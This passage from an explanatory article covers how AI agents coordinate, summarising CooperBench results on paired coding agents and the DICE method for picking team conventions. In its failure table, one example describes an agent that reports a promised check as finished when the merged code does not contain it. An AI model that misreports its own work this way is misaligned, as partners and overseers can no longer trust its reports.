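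They also searched for better principles automatically. One language model proposed changes to the text, and a second, acting as a critic, revised programs to comply with each version. The search kept versions that made separately written programs work better together in Cat and Dog and on the brittle bridge. The resulting one-sentence principle tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have, and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. It did better than the handwritten text for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent and brought modest gains when different models played together. Neither text improved scores in the small Hanabi game.

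### Coding partners that can talk

One message saying "on means cat" would solve Cat and Dog. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that can send such messages. Each of its 652 programming tasks gives two agents different features to add to the same software. The features are compatible, but in 77.3% of tasks the reference solutions change overlapping code. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. An automatic procedure then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

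Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. The single agent failed about half of all tasks because the programming was difficult. The further drop of about 25 percentage points came from dividing the work. Both agents in a pair used the same model, so different developers' conventions cannot explain this drop. The models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

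Letting agents message each other did not significantly raise their success rate, although they used up to 20% of their steps on messages. Messages reduced conflicts between edits to the same lines. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the others. But code that merges without conflicts can still fail. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use.

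Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent hears its partner's plan but writes code as if the partner's changes won't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promises a check at particular lines and reports it finished, but the merged code does not contain it |
| Communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

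Only the last group is mainly a failure to exchange information. In the other two, one agent had stated its plan or promise, and the failure came from what an agent did next. None of these examples involves a clash between two workable conventions, as Cat and Dog does. The shares are rough because they depend on the researchers' judgement of 50 cases.

The remedies differ too, because a principle against arbitrary conventions would not help an agent that has failed to write the code it promised. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the researchers recommend training that rewards coordination, ways to verify that agents have kept their commitments, and regular checks that their code fits together.

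### Choosing a convention for a team of models

Xie and colleagues believe that clashing conventions are a core problem in teams of language models, which often fail to beat one strong model that produces several answers and keeps the best. One agent may divide the task into parts while another expects a debate followed by a joint answer. Either approach could work if both agents used it, but the mixture doesn't, and a small change in a prompt can switch an agent from one to the other. Xie and colleagues argue that most systems specify what information the agents share but not which convention they should follow. Their DICE method adds a reward for randomness to make the equilibrium unique.

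The method has two versions. One learns to adjust only the language models' prompts, and the other also trains a small part of the models' parameters. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the prompt-only version scored on average 4.3 percentage points higher than comparable prompt-based methods, and the version with training scored 8.5 points higher than comparable training methods. These gains are consistent with the diagnosis but do not establish it, since better prompts or training could also improve the agents' individual work. In both versions, one designer adjusts the whole team, so the results do not show that agents tuned by different developers would work together.

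In Cat and Dog, a unique equilibrium would at least favour the safe option. As in the left-right game, it would have to be symmetric between the two equivalent signals, so Bob would learn nothing from the light and Alice's best move would be to remove the wall. But the reward for randomness also makes Alice choose worse moves some of the time.
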